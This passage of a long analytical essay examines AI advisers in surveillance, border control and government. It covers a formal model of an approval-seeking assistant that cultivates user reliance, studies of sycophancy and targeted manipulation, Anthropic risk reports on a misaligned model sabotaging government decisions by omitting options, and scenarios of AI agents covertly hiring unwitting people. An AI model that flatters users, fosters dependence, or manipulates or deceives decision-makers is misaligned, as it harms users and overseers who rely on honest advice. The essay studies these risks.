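Some of the disagreement is about words, since a database that combines sources and ranks people would be an advisory AI system in the sense used here, whatever its owner calls it. The central disagreement is factual and concerns what the human review involved. If the officers' figures were right, the system could have marked up to 3,700 people by mistake, and 20 seconds of review would not have been enough to catch those mistakes. If the military is right, an analyst built a separate case against each person. Only the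 military holds the records of how long reviews took and how many targets analysts rejected.

An error rate of 10% also has different consequences here than on a hospital ward, where a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can often change the treatment the next day.

### Language models in state surveillance

Intelligence analysts read large amounts of text, a task language models do well. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* summarises a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic found people linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran using Claude for surveillance. In Mali, a consultant for the security authorities used it to build a system that gathers data from mobile phone operators and compiles dossiers on people.

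The Chinese cases come closest to advice. Officials had Claude assess the political sensitivity of people's social media posts and identify possible targets for what they called "control", which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. An officer had to act on the list, because Claude could not question anyone. In one case, intelligence work on religious affairs had gone from "many teams of analysts" to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

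At that rate, an analyst has little time to check anything. If the office employed ten people and produced 2,000 investigations a month, each person would have to finish about ten every working day, or one every 48 minutes, including time spent reading the original posts.

The loss of the other analysts may matter even more. Each could have noticed that a post was a joke, or quietly left a name off the list. An intermediary must be willing to refuse in order to protect the people affected, and a smaller office has fewer people who might. Better accuracy would not help either, because an adviser that identified dissidents without error would harm them more than one that made mistakes.

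Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, so these cases are weak evidence of how common the practice is. They probably do not include the most careful users. The company banned the accounts, but its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios that some operators had moved to openly available models. The government in Mali eventually ran its platform locally with other models. None of the cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

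### When nobody finds out that the advice was wrong

After following an alert, doctors usually see the patient again or get another test result, though they don't always learn whether they were right to follow it. Courts may wait years for comparable evidence. Stevenson and Doleac did not try to measure reoffending among Virginia's sex offenders, because most of them were still in prison when the available data ended.

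A decision can also hide the evidence of whether it was right. If a hotline worker decides not to investigate a call, no social worker visits the family, and the county may never learn what a visit would have found. A defendant kept in jail before trial has no chance to show that release would have been safe. The mistakes that come to light are mostly lenient ones, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a robbery. A judge who learned only from visible mistakes would become harsher over time, and so would software trained on the same records without a correction for the missing cases.

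Even when staff spot an error, they may have no way to get it fixed. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes Helios, which replaced an older border-check database in October 2024. Helios is a watch-list system, not an AI adviser, but border officers act on its records much as they would on AI advice. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. Helios had no dedicated system for reporting errors, and the Home Office told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong.

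In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system more than a year after the launch. In the meantime, wrong records led officers to detain people for extra checks, and an officer who had established that a traveller was harmless could not reliably stop the next officer from detaining the same person.

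Courts have no test for the right sentence comparable to the laboratory tests that can usually settle whether a sample contains cancer. Reoffending is a poor substitute, partly because official records count only the crimes that police and prosecutors pursue. Stevenson and Doleac note that the number of a person's past convictions may reflect racial differences in policing as much as differences in behaviour. A score can therefore predict future arrests well and still mislead a judge about who is dangerous. Even a perfect prediction would not settle how much a defendant's youth should affect the sentence.

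Finally, the people affected often don't know there was any advice, so they are unlikely to point out errors in the data behind it, as a patient can when a chart lists the wrong medicine. According to Privacy International, the Home Office does not tell migrants that IPIC exists or how it uses their data, although its records have contained wrong names, photographs or immigration statuses in thousands of cases. The Home Office checks a random sample of the data and rules once a year, which could easily miss an error in one person's file.

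The Home Office argues that publishing its criteria would help people avoid enforcement by making their cases look unimportant. The ICO accepted that this was likely enough to justify withholding the details. The argument is reasonable for the exact rules. It is a much weaker reason not to tell someone which facts an official relied on, because a person can correct a misspelt name without learning how the program ranks cases.

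In August 2025, Privacy International filed a formal complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (Privacy International, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). In October 2026, Chiusi still called IPIC "opaque" in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. Chiusi also said that officials routinely cited national security when they refused requests for information about AI in the immigration system.

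## When the adviser gains from being followed

The Home Office's IPIC applies the same rules however often officials accept its recommendations. But if a developer trains a chat assistant on users' approval, and people who already rely on it approve more readily, training will favour answers that make people rely on it. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the assistant aims only for a high rating.

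In August 2026, Oberman turned this worry into a mathematical model of an adviser that picks its messages to earn as much approval as possible over time. Oberman uses the model to work out when such an adviser would build up its user's reliance and which safeguards would limit the harm.

### How influence grows

The influence coefficient, ε, is the fraction of a person's behaviour that currently follows the adviser. In each round, the adviser sends a message. The person does what it directs with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The coefficient ranges from 0, where the person ignores the adviser, to 1, where they always obey.

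The compliance rate θ in the earlier two-plan example stayed fixed whatever the system recommended. Here, the adviser's own messages change ε:

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

In this formula, ε is the adviser's influence in the current round and ε′ is its influence in the next. δ is the share of influence that fades each round as the person returns to their own judgement. η is how strongly a message builds reliance, which is zero for a plain answer and higher for a message that flatters or encourages dependence. η is multiplied by 1 − ε, the part of the person's behaviour that the adviser does not yet influence, so each such message adds less than the one before.

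Suppose influence is 0.20 and δ is 0.05. After a reliance-building message with η = 0.1, influence rises to 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.27. After a plain answer, it falls to 0.19. If the adviser sent the reliance-building message every round, influence would approach η/(η + δ), or two-thirds here.

Oberman gives the everyday example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later they can't reconstruct the route alone. They may not notice the loss, because they still want to go to the same places.

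### When building reliance pays

In each round, the adviser chooses between answering and cultivating. An answer is as helpful as possible and earns the most approval for its content. A cultivating message is engaging but slightly less useful, so its content earns c less approval. Either way, the user adds a bonus of α × ε, because someone who already defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same message higher.

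Cultivating therefore means giving up c now to raise every later bonus. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the adviser's patience, or discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.95, approval in the next round counts 95% as much as approval now, and the adviser's effective planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 rounds. With γ = 0.5, the horizon is about two rounds.

Consider an adviser that has no influence yet. One cultivating message raises influence by η, which earns an extra αη in the next round. Some of the influence then fades, so the round after earns αη(1 − δ), and so on. After discounting, these gains add up to:

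αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

Cultivating pays if this sum is greater than c. Setting the two equal and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

An adviser whose patience is at or below this threshold does best by answering in every round, while a more patient one does best by cultivating when its influence is low. The threshold is lower when reliance grows quickly or brings a large bonus, and higher when cultivating requires a greater sacrifice or influence fades sooner.

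If influence never fades, the best policy is to cultivate it at the start and then stop, because influence gained early earns the bonus for longer and each further message adds less. Oberman proves that the stopping point is ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ), which approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient adviser would end up with almost complete influence.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

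Oberman's worked example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which makes the patience threshold 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.95 exceeds that threshold, and its first cultivating message returns 0.19 for a cost of 0.1. The formulas imply that, if the relationship never ended, the adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until its influence passed 47%, and then give only plain answers.

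If each session lasts a fixed number of rounds, τ, and influence then returns to zero, a cultivating message in the first round can earn a bonus only in the remaining τ − 1 rounds. Its return is therefore 0.19 × (1 − 0.95^(τ−1)).

| Rounds in a session | Return on first cultivating message | Cost | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.097 | 0.100 | Never cultivate |
| 16 | 0.102 | 0.100 | Cultivate once |

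Later messages have less time to produce a benefit, so if the first one isn't worth sending, none of them is. The best policy cultivates in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

The switch has little effect in a 16-round session, where the adviser gains from only one cultivating message. That message raises its influence from zero to 1%. In a 100-round session, by the same arithmetic, the adviser would send 54 such messages and reach about 42%.

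The number 15 has no practical meaning either, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real assistant. If influence faded by 5% a round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the same adviser would never cultivate. If it faded by 10% or more, the adviser would not gain from cultivating, however patient it was. But in real systems too, the same adviser with the same rewards can behave well in short sessions and badly in long ones, and a developer who tests only short conversations would miss the bad behavior.

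### Why a check at launch is not enough

Suppose a developer confirms before release that people mostly ignore the adviser, so no single message can do much. The finding may be accurate at the time, but it is about ε, which later messages will change.

Repeating the check for every message does not help if each message is allowed an effect as large as the current level of influence. A message can change behaviour only in the fraction ε of cases where the person follows it, so every message passes. A stricter limit would still miss some cultivation, because an assistant can build reliance without changing that day's decision, for example by praising someone's instincts while recommending what they were already about to do.

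To show what a person can lose, Oberman imagines someone choosing in each round between a hard task, which they value at 1, and an easy one, which they value at 0. Left alone, the person always picks the hard task, but the adviser's answers and cultivating messages both point to the easy one. At 47% influence, the person therefore averages 0.53 per round. Oberman proves that a launch check cannot guarantee any limit on this loss below total loss unless it also accounts for how far ahead the adviser's rewards reach.

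The reward for approval gives the adviser a reason to make users rely on it, but doesn't explain why the advice would be bad, which the example assumes. In practice, bad advice could come from ordinary errors, or from users giving higher ratings to advice that is easier to follow.

Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. By this measure, a person who relies on an adviser has lost power even if the adviser always recommends the hard task, because they would be vulnerable if the adviser changed, perhaps after a software update. This standard is demanding, since every patient who trusts a good doctor would fail it. It makes sense for a safety guarantee, but it doesn't show that people should stop relying on good advice.

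### What caps and resets can do

A cap keeps influence below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. For example, an organisation might decide a set share of its cases without consulting the adviser. In the two-task example, a 5% cap limits the loss to 0.05 per round.

The general guarantee is much weaker, because one bad decision can spoil many later rounds. Oberman proves that a cap of ε̄ limits the loss to ε̄/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95 and a gain of at most 1 per round, the person can gain at most 20 in total after discounting. A 2% cap limits the loss to 8, but a 5% cap limits it only to 20, which is no protection. A cap strict enough to guarantee much would also block most of the benefit of good advice, and below the cap the adviser still has a reason to cultivate.

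A reset returns influence to a starting level at regular intervals. If the interval is short enough, as in the 15-round sessions, the session ends before cultivating becomes worthwhile, so the adviser has no incentive to do it. The reset doesn't limit how much influence the adviser could gain within a session if it cultivated anyway. Someone who began each 15-round session following half of the advice could end it following 57%.

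It is also unclear what would count as a reset outside the model. The paper describes it as a memory wipe, but ε describes the person's habits, which deleting a chat history would not erase. A developer could instead reward an assistant in training only for approval within a single short session. That would remove the incentive to invest in later sessions, but people would keep any reliance they had already developed and lose some of the convenience of an assistant that remembers them.

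Neither safeguard undoes past decisions. Oberman illustrates this with a world that has a good state and a bad state from which nobody can return. If the adviser always steers towards the bad state, then even with a 5% cap the person is more likely than not to be there after 14 rounds. Someone who sold their house on bad advice does not get it back when the next session begins. Caps and resets also do not restore skills lost through disuse.

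### People who do more than obey or ignore

In the model, influence fades at the same rate whether the advice turned out well or badly. Real people react to mistakes, as participants did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments when they saw a statistical model's forecasts go wrong. An adviser that kept sending people to the wrong task would probably lose influence if they could tell it was wrong. The model fits best when people can't tell, or when the bad advice is pleasant to follow.

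The model also leaves out people who use the advice to make their own plans, like a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead. Oberman shows that someone who can use the content of messages can secure at least as much as someone who can't, so the model may overstate these people's loss. Whether their position steadily worsens as influence grows is an open mathematical question.

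That result applies to a person who reasons perfectly. Real people draw wrong conclusions, and a misleading message can steer someone who would never obey an instruction. If the assistant wrongly tells the driver that the bridge is closed, the driver will choose a bad route without being told to. The omission therefore hides both a way that people can resist an adviser and a way that an adviser can manipulate them.

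The model also assumes that the person's wishes stay fixed, although a long relationship with an adviser might change them. It uses one number for all advice, but the same person may follow driving directions without thinking and check health advice carefully.

The assumption most worth testing is that cultivating lowers approval at first (c > 0). If c were zero, the patience threshold would also be zero, and an adviser that gave any weight to the next round would cultivate. If c were negative, meaning users preferred the cultivating message from the start, even an adviser that gave weight only to the current round would send it, so short sessions would offer no protection.

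### Flattery that users reward

Experiments suggest that an assistant often loses nothing by flattering its users. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering responses made people surer that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants nonetheless rated these responses as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The assistant therefore seems to gain from cultivating users this way, although participants only said they would use the model again, which is weaker evidence than actually returning to it.

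An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, showed how such preferences can enter training. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in small-scale tests had seemed to like the new version. The quick reversal is mildly reassuring, but people noticed this flattery because it was crude.

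In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others properly. A developer who tested such a model on typical users would see nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens in products.

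### Persuasion across 77,000 people

An adviser can also gain influence by persuading people who are not in the habit of deferring to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. Packing the conversation with information worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

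These results are worrying for advisory systems because they show that developers can train for persuasion and that doing so may reduce accuracy. They don't confirm Oberman's account of how influence grows, because the participants weren't in the habit of obeying the model. They changed their minds after hearing what sounded like facts, a route that Oberman's account leaves out. They also reported opinions after a conversation for a study, and an opinion about a policy is very different from an official's signature or a doctor's prescription.

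### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people defer to an assistant in ordinary use. The team, which includes researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

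The study looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values. Deference alone did not count, since people often have good reason to defer. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

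The risk varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Experiments on whether people follow advice about flight instruments or greenhouse gas figures may therefore be poor evidence about the conversations where deference is most troubling.

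In one pattern, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions on how long to wait before replying. They sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for more. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in this way in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell Claude.

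The false beliefs usually came from the user, who proposed an idea, such as a conspiracy by family members. Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the agreement. Most conversations of this kind escalated. Conversations in which people handed over decisions were more often stable, which gives less support to a model in which following advice leads to following more of it. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, and a study of that kind cannot measure whether ε grows over a relationship, for example whether the same person relies on Claude more in December than in June.

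The ratings test the incentive more directly. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people had acted against their values were rated well below average, but this is partly circular, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret.

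Ratings could be higher because people like a flattering answer when they read it, which would make c negative. They could also be higher because people who already rely on Claude rate everything it writes more highly, which is the bonus α. The data cannot separate these two explanations, but either would reward an adviser for building reliance. Or people who want validation could simply be easier to please, whatever the assistant does.

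A developer's training does not necessarily pass these preferences on. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude generate 3,600 conversations in which an answer might take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such answers. The preference model then chose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Choosing from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement. The preference model was much less biased towards such answers than the raw ratings suggest it could have been, but it did not correct the problem.

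The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or a different group of people had begun leaving ratings.

The automatic classification is rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a "mild" case "moderate" would count as agreement. The figures are good enough to show that these conversations are uncommon and cluster in personal matters, but not to support fine comparisons between assistants.

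### Advice that reaches governments

An AI adviser with influence over a government minister could do serious damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed "decision sabotage within major governments" among eight ways in which a misaligned model (one with aims or behaviour its developers did not intend) might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had already included this route in a pilot report (2025).

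A model that shapes which facts and ideas reach important officials could use this position to influence government action for its own purposes. It could do this without lying, by leaving an option out of a briefing or putting the evidence against the option it favors on the last page. An official who checked every claim in the briefing would still have no reason to notice that an option was missing.

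In Oberman's model, an adviser needs no aim except approval. Anthropic is concerned with a stronger case, where an AI has interests of its own and pursues them across many conversations without raising suspicion. The company rated this task as moderately complex, but thought the AI would have to act often, in many different contexts, to succeed. It estimated that governments account for a large majority of the risk that doesn't come from models used inside AI companies.

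Anthropic was reassured mainly because it had found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had consistent goals that would lead it to sabotage government decisions. Without such goals, the model was unlikely to sabotage decisions often enough to create the risk, so the company considered this finding largely sufficient to rule the risk out. It was also reassured that governments were slow to adopt new technology and gave models limited roles. Officials might also notice strange recommendations or read the model's reasoning, though the company considered this only a weak protection.

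There is less evidence about the model's goals when it works for governments than when it works in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic relied on what it called "a few very lightweight assessments" to judge whether the model would behave differently when managing information for a government. It also acknowledged that it had little visibility into how governments used its models, which made it harder to rule out hidden behaviour planted by an adversary. Researchers have tested whether models are willing to mislead human decision-makers, but a test cannot reproduce years of briefings inside a ministry. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants in some tests where it was told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. An official who asks an assistant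 to get a policy approved at any cost might be giving it a similar instruction.

Slow adoption offers only temporary reassurance. Anthropic said it would have to reconsider its argument if it gained credible evidence that a language model was heavily influencing high-stakes decisions in a major government that used Claude. This is a sensible condition, but the company may be among the last to learn of such influence, because officials can come to depend on a briefing tool gradually and without announcing it.

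By August, Anthropic had stronger models to assess. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month argued that catastrophic harm was less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from Anthropic's own use, but that such harm was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model did try to cause it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, a category that includes the government route, had risen from "very low" to "low".

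METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training models to behave well. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

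The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. They judged the misalignment assessment as a whole, so their verdict does not establish how likely a model is to undermine a government's decisions.

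To run a secret copy of itself, a model would need to find computing power, avoid the security team and keep the copy working. Anthropic rated that task as highly complex and influencing officials as moderately complex, though it expected influencing officials to require more frequent action. A model that advises a government has less to do itself, because the officials already have the authority and staff to act. If the risk is low because models have limited capability, this protection may fail earlier for a model that advises officials than for one that has to carry out its plans alone.

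## Plans carried out by several people

A minister who accepts an AI adviser's plan will rarely carry it out alone. One department writes the letters, another transfers the money, and a contractor sends someone to the site. Each extra person might spot a mistake or a bad purpose, but each also sees less of the plan, which makes either harder to spot.

### The chance that anyone notices

Suppose n people each hold one piece of a harmful plan, and each has a probability d of noticing that something is wrong, independently of the others. One person misses the problem with probability 1 − d, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. This gives:

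probability that someone notices = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

| Chance that each person notices | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 2% each, it would take about 55 people to give the protection that five people give at 20%.

Dividing a plan usually raises the number of people who might notice a problem (n) but lowers each person's chance of noticing it (d), so the overall chance that someone notices can rise or fall. If one person who saw the whole plan would have a 60% chance of noticing the problem, five people with a piece each are more likely to notice it only if each has more than about a 17% chance.

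The bottom row of the table applies when actions cause harm only in combination. For example, one doctor might prescribe a blood thinner and another, at a different clinic, might prescribe the same patient a painkiller. Either drug may be fine alone, but together they can cause serious bleeding. If neither doctor can see the other's prescription, more careful doctors would miss the danger too. A pharmacist who fills both prescriptions could catch it.

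The formula also assumes that people miss things independently, which is doubtful when one adviser writes everybody's instructions. Suppose its explanation is so convincing half the time that nobody questions it, and the rest of the time each of five people has a 40% chance of noticing the problem. Each person still has a 20% chance on average, but the chance that at least one of them notices falls from 67% to 46%.

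Noticing helps only if the person speaks up in time to someone who can stop the plan. If s is the probability that a person who notices does this, d in the formula becomes d × s. If five people are involved, d is 20% and s is 50%, the chance of stopping the plan is 41%.

Making people quicker to object also means they object to more harmless plans. If each of five people has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless plan, about 23% of harmless plans will meet an objection. An organisation where one plan in 1,000 is harmful would then hear objections to about 226 harmless plans for every harmful one it had a chance to stop. Its managers might well learn to dismiss objections by reflex, as the ward nurse does with sepsis alerts.

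### Groups that fail to pool what they know

People who each know a different part of a plan could in principle share what they know and work out the whole. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how well groups do this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students read about three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts, and then discussed whom to choose. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. The share fell to 24% in one version and 12% in another, although these groups still held every fact between them.

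Part of the reason is the same arithmetic that applies to noticing. A fact comes up in discussion if at least one person who knows it mentions it. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. The discussion therefore mostly covers what everyone already knew. Members had also formed a preference from their own partial facts before the discussion, and the others' partial facts often supported the same preference.

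The result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, pooled 65 studies and found that groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

The participants were mostly students with nothing at stake, and people whose jobs or safety depended on the answer might ask each other more questions. But the experiments also made it easy to share information, because the students sat in one room, had been told to talk, and knew who else was in the group. A clerk and a courier who each carry out one step of an AI system's plan may not know that the other exists.

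### Leaving it to someone else

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané studied what people do when the problem is obvious. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. One participant, whose voice was a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could act instead.

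In the formula, s fell as n rose, and the two changes almost exactly cancelled out. If five witnesses each have a 31% chance of acting, independently of each other, there is an 84% chance that at least one acts. With two witnesses at 62% each, that chance is 86%. On these figures, the victim was no better off with five witnesses than with one. Such a close match is partly luck, because the groups had only 13 to 26 students each.

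Bystanders can respond better in real emergencies. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present. Those bystanders could see the victim and each other, and could tell that nobody had yet done anything. Darley and Latané's students lacked this information, as do people who carry out parts of a plan from different offices.

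People also seem more willing to go along with harm when they have only a small part in it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) also describes a variation in which the participant did only a subsidiary task in the accompanying memory test while someone else, secretly working for Milgram, pressed the switch. In that version, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

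The variation changed two things at once, since participants had a smaller role and also watched somebody else obey. Many participants may also have doubted that the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry et al., 2019) reanalysed Milgram's records and found that participants who believed in the shocks were more likely to refuse. Even so, 37 out of 40 is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a person in a minor role will object. Most people who carry out one part of a plan learn far less than these participants, who could hear the apparent victim protest.

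In February 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a hidden-camera show, and that they had already done harmless pranks for the men who hired them. Prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing. No court settled the question, because prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one woman and accepted a guilty plea to a lesser charge from the other. If their account is true, the women carried out the most important part of a murder planned entirely by humans, without knowing it was a murder.

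### An AI that acts through people who do not know why

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, describes a very intelligent AI that has an internet connection but no body. The AI makes a scientific breakthrough, orders materials from ordinary suppliers, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get at least one person to assemble them into a simple tool. It then uses that tool to make better ones until it no longer needs people. The suppliers fill what looks like a routine order, and the helper never learns what the work is for.

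Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that an AI without hands is harmless. To support that argument, the scenario only has to be possible, and its details could be wrong. As a forecast, it faces several objections.

Critics first doubt the science, because a design that works on paper often fails in the laboratory. Finding out why takes experiments, and no amount of intelligence removes the need for them entirely. This is a good objection to a plan meant to succeed within days, but it is weaker against a plan that takes years, since AI can also help design the experiments.

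Strangers also make mistakes, arrive late and misread instructions. If a plan has ten steps and a different person is hired for each, with a 90% chance of doing it properly, all ten steps succeed only 35% of the time. An AI could hire two people for every step. If either one is enough and their failures are unrelated, the plan would succeed about 90% of the time, but twice as many people would have a chance to notice the plan. If each person has a 2% chance of noticing, going from ten people to twenty raises the chance that at least one does from 18% to 33%. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one notices is already 89% with ten people.

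The objection that strangers are unreliable is strongest when helpers can tell from their own piece that something is wrong. If they can't, the AI can make up for unreliable people by hiring more of them, which takes only money and time. But each replacement takes days, and somebody has to check that the work was done as ordered. Suppliers may also refuse an order that makes no sense to them. A plan that depends on strangers would probably be slow and leave a long trail of messages and payments, which gives investigators more to find than a plan that software carries out alone.

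### Errands that software can post

In 2008 an AI system would have had to find its helpers one at a time. RentAHuman now advertises that "AI agents can now hire people in the real world", and people can post tasks there too. Whoever posts a task specifies the job, the place and the proof required, then chooses a worker or lets an AI agent choose. The site releases the payment after they approve the proof. It claims more than 787,000 profiles, though some of those people may not be ready to work.

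*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit physical crimes through people it hires, because they can do things like drive a car or move objects. Whether the worker would share the guilt is a separate question. It is hard to tell how much of this hiring AI agents already do.

The best evidence comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, which collected all 303 task listings publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site launched. Of these, 99 (33%) came through programmatic channels, which let software submit a listing without anyone filling in a web form. The site labelled nearly all of these 99 as posted by humans.

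The channel shows only how a listing reached the site, so this doesn't establish that 99 AI agents were posing as people. A person can use the same connection directly, or tell an AI assistant exactly what to post and approve the wording. The "human" label is also weak evidence of deceit, because 300 of the 303 listings had it, whatever the channel, and it may be a default that few people change.

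The study finds signs of automation. Among accounts that used a connection designed for AI tools, the busiest posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Many listings had nearly identical titles, and a few gave an address for results that works only on the poster's own computer, which a person writing by hand would have no reason to include. This is good evidence that software posted the tasks, but much weaker evidence about who decided on them, because someone can write an instruction once and have a script send it twenty times.

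The count could also be too low, since a program that controls an ordinary web browser looks like a person to the site. So 99 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of tasks that AI agents thought of themselves. The researchers found a few listings that seem to be the work of an agent, but say they can't rule out that a person was behind them. One listing offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body," which could be an agent's idea or a person's joke.

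More than half of the listings dated from launch week, when curious programmers were probably trying out the site. The share of programmatic listings fell to 24% afterwards. These figures may have changed since.

Workers see only their own task, so it makes little difference to them whether an AI or a person is behind the listing. One listing asked someone to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours. A company updating a directory would make the same request, and so would someone with a harmful purpose. Even an alert worker would find nothing suspicious in it, so d is close to zero.

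The marketplace can see more than any worker, including every task that one account has posted. The researchers wrote seven simple rules for screening listings, which flagged 52 of the 303, only one of them wrongly. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, since the researchers wrote them after labelling the same listings. Each rule also covers only one listing at a time, so the rules could catch a task that is suspicious in itself but not a harmful plan made of innocent tasks. Comparing an account's tasks with each other would help, though it would miss any part of the plan that the poster bought elsewhere.

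The figures also give some support to the objection about coordinating strangers. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places for workers, because some wanted hundreds of people for the same small job. People sent in tens of thousands of applications, but posters had filled fewer than 3% of the places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker on record. One of the researchers did a small task as a test and was never accepted or paid. Many people were willing to work, but there were few signs that requesters got much done through the site. A two-week-old marketplace is bound to be disorganised, so this may have changed.

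### A shop with an AI manager

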